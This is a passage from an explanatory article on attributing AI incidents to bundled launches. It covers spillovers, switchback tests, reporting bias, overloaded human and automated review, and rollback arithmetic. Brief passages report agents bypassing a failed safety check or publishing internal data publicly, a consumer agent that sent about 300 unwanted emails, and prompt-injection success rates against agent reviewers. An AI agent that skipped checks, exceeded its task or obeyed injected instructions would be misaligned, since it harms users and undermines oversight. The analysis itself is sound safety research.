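The same thing could hide harm in the assistant. Suppose much of the new feature's harm comes from overloading the servers. The rate is 24 per million with the feature off for all new users and 60 with it on for all of them. With the feature on for a random half, the rate might be 52 among users who have it and 36 among those who don't. The test would measure an effect of 16 per million, although the full launch adds 36. The missing harm includes the rise from 24 to 36 among users without the feature, which economists and statisticians call a spillover.

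A rise in the control group's incident rate as the feature reaches more users would be a warning sign, though Spang and colleagues note that such comparisons over time can also reflect holidays or changes by other teams.

### Assigning regions or hours

To measure a shared effect, the developer has to give the same version to everyone who shares it. If each region has its own servers, the developer can randomly choose which regions get the feature. Users can then slow down others in their region without distorting the comparison between regions. The estimate is less precise, though, because ten regions provide only ten independent units, even if each has a million sessions. Separating users by region also does little to stop a trick from spreading on social media.

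*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes other ways to compare large groups. In a staggered rollout, each group gets the change at a different time. In a synthetic control design, analysts combine several groups into a better comparison than any single group would provide.

If there is only one group, the developer can switch all of it back and forth. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way to set fares. Giving the new fares to only some drivers would affect the others, so companies treat the whole city as one unit and randomly decide which version it gets in each period. Two weeks contain 336 hourly periods.

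The main difficulty is that one period's effects can carry over into the next. Bojinov and colleagues report that the effects of temporary fare increases usually fade after one or two hours. According to *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), frequent switching balances the two versions better over time, but longer periods allow earlier effects to fade.

To separate the effects of overload from those of the new audience, the developer could serve the same users from extra servers during randomly chosen two-hour periods. After two weeks, it would have about 10 million sessions with the extra servers and 10 million without. Under ideal conditions, it could detect a difference of about 10 incidents per million sessions. Real results would be less precise because some hours are riskier than others for reasons unrelated to load.

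In the basic multiple-group design described in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), all groups switch versions together. If the assistant's regions have separate servers, the developer could instead draw a separate schedule for each region, so that one bad hour does not affect only one version.

Switching back and forth between conditions will not measure the effects of copying or of attackers' attention, because people who have learned a trick will still know it in the next period, and a famous product will still be well known.

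### When people report more

All these methods count recorded incidents, and growth can change what people record:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share recorded

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix these three quantities. Suppose the assistant's true rate has always been 200 incidents per million sessions. If the developer recorded 10 per cent of them before the launch and 30 per cent afterwards, the recorded rate would rise from 20 to 60 per million sessions even though the assistant was as safe as before.

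Drug safety has a long record of this problem, because regulators rely heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. *Disproportionality analysis of biliary adverse events associated with fibrates* cites a median under-reporting rate of nearly 94 per cent. When people report so few cases, a modest change in their reporting habits can multiply the count. Reports often peak soon after a drug goes on sale. They can rise again after a warning or a publication, an effect researchers call stimulated reporting.

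A change to the thyroid drug Levothyrox in France shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of side-effect reports. In 2017 the manufacturer replaced some of the inactive ingredients, the press covered the change heavily, and France opened a website for reporting side effects. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, and researchers who looked for a pharmacological explanation found none.

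Adopo, Daynes and colleagues (2022), in *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, counted 197 patient reports about the drug's active ingredient between 2011 and 2016. From 2017 to 2020, patients submitted 28,370 through the website and 6,502 by other routes. The researchers could not isolate the website's effect because it opened everywhere at once, leaving no region for comparison.

Health professionals' reports on the same ingredient provide a rough check. There were 5,724 in the six earlier years and 8,068 in the four later ones, so the yearly number about doubled, while the yearly number from patients rose more than 250-fold. Both groups were reporting on the same drug, so most of the increase probably reflects a change in who was reporting and why, though some patients may have had real reactions to the new formula.

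A similar change in New Zealand produced more than 1,400 reports in 18 months, compared with 14 in the previous 30 years. *The Nocebo Effect* attributes this partly to patients' expectations, which can cause real symptoms. By contrast, *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that health professionals in Israel in 2011 did not connect patients' symptoms with the new formula because they did not know about it. Reports can therefore overstate or understate the problems a launch caused, depending on how well it was publicised.

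Publicity does not always have such large effects. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs that had been the subject of US safety alerts. For 43 of them, they also assigned a sham alert dated 15 months before the real one. Reports rose by at least half after 7 of the real alerts and after 7 of the sham ones. Some drugs showed clear signs of stimulated reporting, but most did not.

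The sham alerts came earlier in each drug's time on the market, when sales may have been growing faster, so the comparison could have hidden a modest effect. Most of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., which may have had an interest in finding the data reliable. Still, the study is a useful corrective to earlier research, which generally looked at one drug or group of drugs. A developer that attributes a rise in incidents to the press should have evidence for that explanation.

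Changes to the reporting system can have the same effect without any publicity. *Switch in Adverse Event Reporting Forms Increased Quality and Quantity of Reports* (Brennan, 2019) describes a US study in which a form in plainer language brought in more and better reports. Adding a "report a problem" button to the assistant would probably do the same.

New features can also change what gets recorded. A developer may never find out that an assistant gave bad advice about a purchase, but if the assistant makes the purchase itself, there will be a receipt and perhaps a complaint. Removing a feature can distort the record too. When OpenAI withdrew its "discoverable links" feature, a single automated clean-up accounted for more than 80 per cent of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative in 2024. Trout and colleagues had to exclude those actions to compare 2024 with 2025.

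A randomised feature flag helps correct for publicity, since users with and without the feature read the same news. If both groups report twice as many of their incidents, the ratio between their rates stays the same, although the difference doubles. The flag does not help if the feature makes incidents easier to record. In that case the developer could run the same detection software on stored sessions from both groups, or compare only incidents serious enough that someone would almost certainly have reported them. The French data give the second approach some support, because 26 per cent of patients' reports described serious reactions, compared with 63 per cent of professionals'.

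### Missing denominators in AI incident data

Public databases of AI incidents have all these problems and usually lack a measure of exposure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, almost all in English, and that volunteers submit only a small fraction of those. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for more reports on an incident once new articles added nothing or time ran out. Such databases also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), so a product may appear more often only because it has become well known.

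Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of incidents. They searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

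They then estimated exposure, defined as conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The estimates suggest that these conversations tripled while harmful responses grew much less.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
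| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these figures, chatbots harmed more people in total but became safer per conversation. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59 per cent probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

Trout and colleagues tried something similar for generative AI as a whole. They built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of use from user numbers, computing and spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The ratio still fell in nearly every case when they left out one or two data sources.

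That is reasonable evidence that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use. It is weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the press may be losing interest in ordinary failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra attention AI now receives. If so, the true rate fell less than the recorded rate, and leaving out a source or two would not reveal this if most sources under-report.

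Better denominators must come mainly from the companies that run these systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with them to obtain their internal audit data, and logging near misses, meaning failures that someone caught before they took effect. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses for decades. For an AI assistant, such logs would help show whether the system is making more mistakes or people are catching fewer of them.

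## How autonomy and scale compound each other

People may catch fewer of an AI system's mistakes because there are too many actions to check, even if the system gets no worse. A more autonomous system takes more actions per task without asking anyone, and a larger audience gives it more tasks. Reviewers may be able to keep up with either change alone but not with both.

### A model of limited review

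Suppose an assistant gets one action in 1,000 wrong. Its reviewers can check 2,000 actions a day before they take effect, and they catch every error they see. On days with more actions, they check a random 2,000 and the rest go ahead unchecked.

| Tasks a day | Actions per task | Actions a day | Errors made | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 5 | 3 |
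| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 50 | 48 |

The separate effects of autonomy and scale add up to 11 escaped errors a day (3 + 8). The actual number is 48, so their interaction accounts for the other 37.

Most of that interaction would exist without any reviewers. The expansion adds 9,000 tasks, each with four extra actions, which makes 36,000 actions and 36 errors that neither change would produce alone. The reviewers add only one more error to the interaction, but they also hide the problem. The developer starts with no escaped errors, so it cannot forecast the result by multiplying either, because the forecast would always be zero.

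Whether autonomy and scale appear to compound each other also depends on the unit of exposure. Per 1,000 tasks, the four cells have 0, 3, 0.8 and 4.8 escaped errors, so the combined effect is larger than the 3.8 that the separate effects add up to. Per 1,000 actions, they have 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum of 1.4. It cannot reach that sum because the assistant makes only one error per 1,000 actions.

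In the running example, the new feature adds more incidents per session among new users than among existing ones. A shortage of reviewers could produce that pattern even if new users were as careful as existing ones. The developer could check for this by counting errors both before and after review.

### Changing the assumptions

The size of the interaction depends on how the review works. This table's two rows on risky actions assume that every error is among the actions the reviewers consider risky.

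| Assumption | Neither change | Five actions per task | Ten times the tasks | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 37 |
| Reviewers catch half the errors they see | 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 49 | 36.5 |
| Reviewers can check 10,000 actions a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Capacity grows with the number of tasks | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| Reviewers check only the riskiest 7.2% of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
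| Reviewers check only the riskiest 4% of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity grows with the number of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Imperfect review makes little difference to the interaction between autonomy and scale, because most actions go unreviewed after the expansion. Hiring five times as many reviewers reduces the harm but makes the interaction slightly larger. The interaction also becomes harder to foresee, because testing either change alone would now reveal no problem.

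The interaction disappears if the reviewers can check all the risky actions. If 4 per cent of the 50,000 daily actions are risky, there are 2,000 to check, which is exactly the reviewers' capacity. If 7.2 per cent are risky, there are 3,600, and 22 of the 50 errors escape review.

The figure of 7.2 per cent comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, and 720 needed approval to go beyond it. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 and rejected 7. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

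### How closely people supervise agents

For many agents the reviewer is the user, so review capacity grows with the audience, as in the fourth row of the table. But actual users catch far fewer errors than the reviewers in the model. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and used to ask for permission before most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

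The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The share they approved therefore rose from 83 to 95 per cent, so a dangerous command was about 15 per cent more likely to get through late in a session. The larger number of commands in a long session adds much more risk than the testers' tiredness.

Real users do not seem to be very careful, though they may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of individual permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they may supervise better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on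 interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task seems, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are.

Users also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still paying attention. Some of the difference in autonomy may arise because people who distrust an agent are less likely to keep using it.

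If users of the assistant behaved similarly, its autonomy would keep growing after the launch. With traffic steady at 10 million sessions a week, the number of sessions without approvals could rise from 2 million to 4 million without any new features or users. The developer's release notes would contain nothing to explain the resulting incidents.

Growth in the number of users can also hide a trend in autonomy. The longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users worked with the agent differently, and that people may also have returned from the holidays to more limited tasks, but it cannot separate these explanations.

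### Automated review

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes a weakness in each of three ways to approve an agent's actions. Approving each action takes effort, automated review can be opaque, and rules that users write in advance may not fit later cases. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer automated checks as the only alternative to constant requests for approval.

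An automated reviewer can check every action, so it has no fixed capacity to exceed. In the model, if it caught 89 per cent of errors, 5.5 a day would escape after both changes, compared with 48. The interaction would shrink to about 4.

That may be too optimistic for ordinary mistakes, which are less obvious than the commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. At 17 per cent, the reviewer in the model would miss 8.5 errors a day.

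Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Its published safety figures come only from Claude Code. People who use a general assistant may give vaguer instructions than programmers do, and most of the failures Anthropic examined were misjudgements about whether the user had agreed to something.

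### Longer chains of actions

If each action has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that a task of *n* actions contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one error in 1,000 actions, that is 0.5 per cent for five actions, 4.9 per cent for 50 and 39 per cent for 500. The risk per task grows almost in proportion to the number of actions at first and then more slowly, even though the risk per action stays the same.

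Longer tasks tend to get less supervision. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program) by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, so the share without human involvement rises from 13 to 33 per cent. If a complex task also has five times as many calls, it has about 13 times as many calls without human involvement (5 × 33/13).

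A Claude model made these classifications and could not see any checks that customers made later. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly offsets the lost supervision.

Errors in a chain of steps are not always independent, because an obstacle can lead an agent to try something riskier. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An agent is less likely to meet such an obstacle in a short task.

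### The same mistake in many copies

Many users of an assistant run copies of the same model. Suppose a shared fault makes every copy fail on one day in 1,000. With 10,000 single-action tasks a day, the average is still 10 errors a day, but the developer sees a long run of days without errors and then 10,000 errors in a single day. A year-long trial would have about a 70 per cent chance of missing the fault, however many users it had. On the bad day, though, the reviewers would notice almost immediately and could stop the service.

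Attackers can deliberately make copies fail together. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read, and the same page may work against thousands of agents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automated reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

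If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4 per cent. But ten attempts at the same attack will often have the same result. If they always did, there would be only 72 independent results and the limit would be about 4 per cent. An attacker can try many pages and reuse the one that works, so the larger figure is the safer one for a developer with millions of users.

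### Agents that act on one another's output

Agents increasingly give parts of a job to other agents, and the second agent may be unable to tell what the user wanted. Anthropic explains that one agent's instruction reaches the next as though it came from the user, so even an unauthorised task looks authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up some old files, and the agent tells a second one to delete a shared archive. A reviewer that sees only the second agent's conversation will find a clear instruction to delete the archive.

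When one agent hands a task to another, Claude Code checks the task and can refuse it. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it, but at that point the reviewer can only add a warning. Anthropic published no figures on how often either check finds a problem, so the design shows that its engineers took the risk seriously but not how common it is.

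Autonomy and scale could compound because each multiplies the number of new errors that one error causes. Suppose each agent's output goes to two others, and each of them has a 20 per cent chance of acting on an error and passing on a new one. One error then causes 0.4 more on average, each of those causes another 0.4, and the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. Doubling the number of agents that receive the output raises the 0.4 to 0.8 and the total to 5. Doubling the chance that each one acts on an error, for example by removing a human check, has the same effect. Doing both raises the 0.4 to 1.6, so each error causes more than one other on average, and the errors multiply until someone stops them.

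### Harm that builds up before anyone looks

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from all the actions together. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) retells a Business Insider story about a co-founder of the startup Plato, who asked one of OpenAI's dots to organise an office move. When the dot asked him questions, he told it to manage by itself. It sent about 300 emails over several days to movers, insurers and building managers, often three or four in a row. It asked people to confirm obvious details and told some of them unnecessary things about the others. The movers complained that they could not keep up, and the co-founder still had no movers when he finally checked.

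OpenAI's documentation describes an automated check of the recipient and content before a dot sends an email. Most of the 300 emails would probably pass that check individually. Claude Code stops and goes back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but a limit like that would not have helped either, because these emails weren't blocked. A daily limit on emails, or a message to the user after the first 20, might have worked.

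This is one user's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider. Still, it shows how autonomy lengthens the time before anyone intervenes. The damage is roughly

harmful actions = number of agents × harmful actions per hour × hours before someone stops them

Autonomy raises the last two terms and a larger audience raises the first. One dot sending 300 emails is a nuisance to a few firms, but 10,000 dots doing the same would send 3 million. InternetUA also mentions an earlier report that OpenAI's agents had flooded the servers of Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, with requests.

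### Dots and Muse

OpenAI and Meta both expanded the audience and autonomy of their consumer agents in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. Users can write rules for what their dot may do, and a separate check reviews actions before the dot takes them.

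According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots began texting some Pro subscribers in the US on October 28, including with unrequested updates. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan, along with the payment and password features. It also added a view of background work where users can stop or redirect a task, as Ortiz reports, and users must approve purchases. OpenAI therefore expanded supervision along with autonomy, which is sensible but adds another simultaneous change. It also plans to give dots their own email addresses.

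Meta opened its agent, Muse, to a much larger audience from the start, announcing it on September 8 as a personal agent for everyone (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about a quarter of the people who set it up use it daily (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). Among active users who bought things through Muse, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average.

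The amount of money the agents could access also grew. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which gives it a reason to keep purchases easy.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of exposure for such agents, because an agent that acts without a prompt can also have an incident without one. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch showing that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week, and that more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt. To compare Muse with dots, or either agent with itself a month earlier, researchers would need to know how many actions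 the agents took and how many of those a person checked.

### Whether wide use makes agents safer

Some faults are so rare that only wide use will reveal them, which is a serious argument for expanding quickly. Anthropic had only 52 real cases for its test of overeager actions because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. With ten times as many cases, the plausible range for the 17 per cent miss rate would narrow from 9–30 per cent to about 14–21 per cent.

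Data from real use can also mislead. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for automated review because every dangerous command went to both a person and the automated reviewer.

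Some improvements don't need a large audience. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that limiting dots to Pro subscribers saved computing power and would help the company and its users learn how people use dots. Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a safety company that supplied artificial attacks, and reduced its automated reviewer's miss rate on those attacks from 12 to 7 per cent.

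Wide use can reveal the need for better safeguards and pay for them. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode needs, so they no longer save money by turning it off. But a company may also want to promise its users privacy. Сизов reports that a planned version of Muse will prevent even Meta from seeing what users do with it. This would protect users' data, but Meta would learn less from the agent's mistakes.

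Finding a fault sooner does not necessarily reduce the harm it does. Suppose a new fault causes 10 incidents per million sessions, the developer recognises it after 20 incidents, and a repair takes two days. With 1 million sessions a week, the developer takes two weeks to recognise the fault, and the total is about 23 incidents. With 10 million, the developer takes less than a day and a half, but the total is about 49 incidents, because ten times as many sessions use the faulty version during the repair. If the developer could switch off the faulty feature within two hours of recognising the fault, the larger service would have about 21 incidents.

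## Tracing incidents after a bundled change

Suppose the developer has launched the new audience and the new feature together, with no randomised flag and no holdback, and the assistant's incidents have risen from 20 to 60 per million sessions. To find the cause, it makes sense for an investigator to start with the logs, which are easy to reread, and to remove changes from the live service only if the cause is still unclear.

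### Timing

The first step in tracing an incident is to list everything that changed. In a hypothetical example from *Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026), a team releases a new rule for retrying failed requests and credits it when the service responds faster within an hour. But in the same hour, another system had added servers, and some traffic had moved away from an overloaded region. When the team repeats the release without the extra servers, the service slows down and an incident follows. The paper recommends an "intervention log" that records the time, place and purpose of each change, along with whatever else changed in the same period.

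With such a list, software can look for changes that happened just before the trouble started. *An Intelligent, End-To-End Analytics Service for Safe Deployment in Large-Scale Cloud Infrastructure* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Gandalf, a Microsoft system that compares each fault with every rollout in progress, by time and by place, and ranks the possible causes. For rollouts to the software that manages Microsoft's cloud, Li and colleagues report a precision of 94.9 per cent and a recall of 99.8 per cent, which means that about one in 20 of the rollouts Gandalf flagged was not at fault, and that it missed about one bad rollout in 500. Knowing the place helps a lot, because when a rollout has reached only some machines, they can be compared with the rest.

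In *Praxium*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how close together changes can be before timing no longer shows which one caused a fault. They installed five software packages, one after another, in part of a test application. One package contained a planted fault, such as a memory leak. For each installation, their system used data from before the installation to forecast how the application would have behaved without it, then compared the forecast with what happened. It discarded installations whose effect was not statistically significant (a p-value of 0.01 or more) and identified the remaining one with the largest average effect as the cause.

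The system identified the installation that caused the fault in all nine trials, three each with installations 10, 5 and 2 minutes apart. Guessing would be right one time in five, but nine trials are too few to rule out a true success rate as low as about 72 per cent. The faults were artificial, and exactly one installation was responsible in each trial. Kumar and colleagues add that their monitoring took readings every 30 seconds, so it probably could not distinguish two installations made within the same half minute.

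The assistant's incidents are much rarer than readings of memory use, at about one every 17 minutes even after the launch. To detect the feature's effect on new users, a rise from 24 to 60 incidents per million sessions, the developer needs about 0.51 million sessions with the feature and as many without it. At 10 million sessions a week, the new audience would have to arrive nearly nine hours before the feature. If it arrived three hours before, the developer would have about four incidents from those three hours, which is too few.

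Timing is also a poor guide to the cause when a change takes a while to have an effect. Users may need days to discover a new feature, and an investigator who sorts incidents by complaint date will blame whatever the developer released that week. When two changes do harm mainly in combination, an investigator who relies on timing will blame whichever came second, as also happens when a developer expands a service in steps.

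*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) ran into several of these problems at once. It examined a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers had scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. The company released new versions of the agent on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The vendor of the agent's underlying models launched new models on April 23, July 7 and July 9, but the company had fixed the names of the model versions it used, so those launches should have changed nothing.

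The vendor's launches could therefore serve as placebo dates. If scores moved as much on a date when nothing changed as on the date of a release, the release would be a poor explanation. In April the check was partly reassuring. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before each date with the two after. The overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations around the company's release and by only 0.02 around the vendor's launch 11 days later. But critical failures rose by similar amounts, 4.7 percentage points around the first date and 4.0 around the second, because two of the batches counted towards both comparisons. In July the vendor's launches and the company's release were so close together that the batches could not separate them.

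The largest single improvement, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release. Zhang and Esposito suggest that someone may have changed settings that the company's code records did not cover, or that the vendor may have updated a model without changing its name. The mix of applicants had also changed, with software jobs rising from 17 per cent of interviews in March to 27 per cent in May. The April release could also have taken several batches to show its full effect, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

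The measurement had also changed, because a stricter reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. This made a real improvement look like no improvement. The researchers could correct for it only because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. For the assistant, the investigator should add anything that affected how people or software detect incidents to the list of changes.

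### Comparing groups that changed at different times

A launch rarely reaches every region on the same day, so the regions still waiting for it can serve as a comparison group. Suppose regions A and B both have the new audience, only A has received the feature, and a holiday in the same week adds 5 incidents per million everywhere.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, which gets the feature | 24 | 65 | 41 |
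| Region B, which does not | 24 | 29 | 5 |

Subtracting B's change from A's gives 36, the true effect of the feature on new users. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of the holiday, which we would have attributed to the feature if we had only compared A with its own past.

The method assumes that without the feature the incident rates in the two regions would have changed by the same amount. An investigator can check whether the rates moved together in earlier weeks, though that does not prove they would have kept doing so. The assumption is especially doubtful if the developer chose the first region because of its recent record. For example, if region A went first because it had just had an unusually quiet month, its rate would probably have risen anyway.

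Bundles make this harder because the comparison group may be receiving other changes. Suppose region A gets the new audience and the feature together and goes from 20 to 60 incidents per million, while region B gets only the new audience and goes from 20 to 24. The difference between the two increases, 40 − 4, is again 36. But if B's newcomers are less careful than A's and add 14 incidents per million instead of 4, the same calculation gives 26 for the feature, because the audience's effect no longer cancels out.

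A change that region B received long ago can also bias the comparison. Suppose B already has the new audience, and B's incident rate falls from 24 to 21 as those users learn to use the assistant. Region A, which has only old users, gets the feature, and its rate rises from 20 to 30. Subtracting B's change from A's makes the feature appear to add 13 when it adds 10.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that the usual regression makes both kinds of comparison without the analyst noticing. The regression gives each region and each week its own baseline and estimates one effect for each change. When effects vary between regions or over time, some regions can get negative weights, so the feature could appear to reduce incidents even if it increased them everywhere. The estimate can also include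 part of the other changes' effects. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating US state policies, warns that staggered dates can bias the classic method even with a single policy if its effects vary.

The remedy is to be stricter about which groups to compare. To isolate the feature, the investigator compares regions where only the feature changed between two dates with regions that began with the same set of changes and kept that set unchanged. Few regions may qualify. When de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined a study of two US daycare regulations, they could match only a small number of cases, but the stricter estimate was much closer to zero than the usual one. Adding the other changes to the analysis is not always an improvement. They found that including both regulations in the usual regression made its largest possible bias almost five times what it was with only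 one.

Governments in different places often adopt the same policies at nearly the same time. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, studied 13 databases of social policies. For 65 per cent of the policies, the other policies in the database explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in where and when governments adopted them. In simulations, this overlap increased the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57, so a typical study would need about 57 times as much data to match the precision possible if governments had adopted each policy independently.

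Matthay and colleagues suggest evaluating policies as a set if governments always adopt them as a set. The assistant's developer could do the same if it will never offer the feature without the new audience. It would know that the package adds 40 incidents per million, which is enough to decide whether to keep it but of little help in improving it.

### Rollback and ablation

When the existing data have no suitable comparison, the investigator can create one by removing a change. Engineers call this a rollback when they do it to a live service. Researchers call it ablation when they remove one component at a time from a complete system, as Anthropic has done with the instructions in a prompt.

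The rate has risen by 40 incidents per million since the launch. Switching off the assistant's feature lowers it by 36, or 90 per cent of the rise, and restoring the old audience while keeping the feature lowers it by 30, or 75 per cent, so whichever change the developer removes first will look like the main cause. The two falls add up to 66, which is more than the whole rise.

The extra 26 is the interaction between the two changes. Those incidents occur only when both changes are present, so removing either one prevents them, and they count in both falls. Both measurements are correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the two falls as shares of a total.

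Attributable fractions in epidemiology follow the same arithmetic. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines one version, the excess fraction, as the share of cases beyond the number expected if the risk factor were at its baseline level. The excess fraction is two thirds for the whole launch, 60 per cent for the feature (360 of 600 incidents) and 50 per cent for the audience (300 of 600). The feature and audience fractions add up to 110 per cent, even though 200 of the incidents would have happened at the old rate.

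*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes research that attributed 39.1 per cent of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8 per cent to alcohol, 19.0 per cent to a diet low in fruit, 18.6 per cent to high body mass and 7.3 per cent to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8 per cent, even before any other cause is counted. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out that the overlap is useful in one way, because a case with several causes offers several opportunities to prevent it.

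Rollbacks can also make harmful changes look harmless. Suppose a new model and a new prompt each disable the same safety check, and either alone raises the rate to 60. Rolling back only one of them leaves the rate at 60, so an investigator who tried each separately would wrongly rule out both. When no single rollback helps, the next step is to roll back several changes together.

A rollback also does not restore the conditions that existed before the change. Users who learned a risky habit from the feature may keep it, and the developer can't reasonably remove a new audience just to test its effect. Smaller services also risk mistaking chance for an effect of the rollback. Developers usually roll back after a bad week, and if that week was partly bad luck, the next will tend to be better whatever they do. The best protection is to switch the feature off for a random half of users. At 10 million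 sessions a week, the assistant's developer could measure the feature's effect on new users this way in about 17 hours.

### Delta debugging

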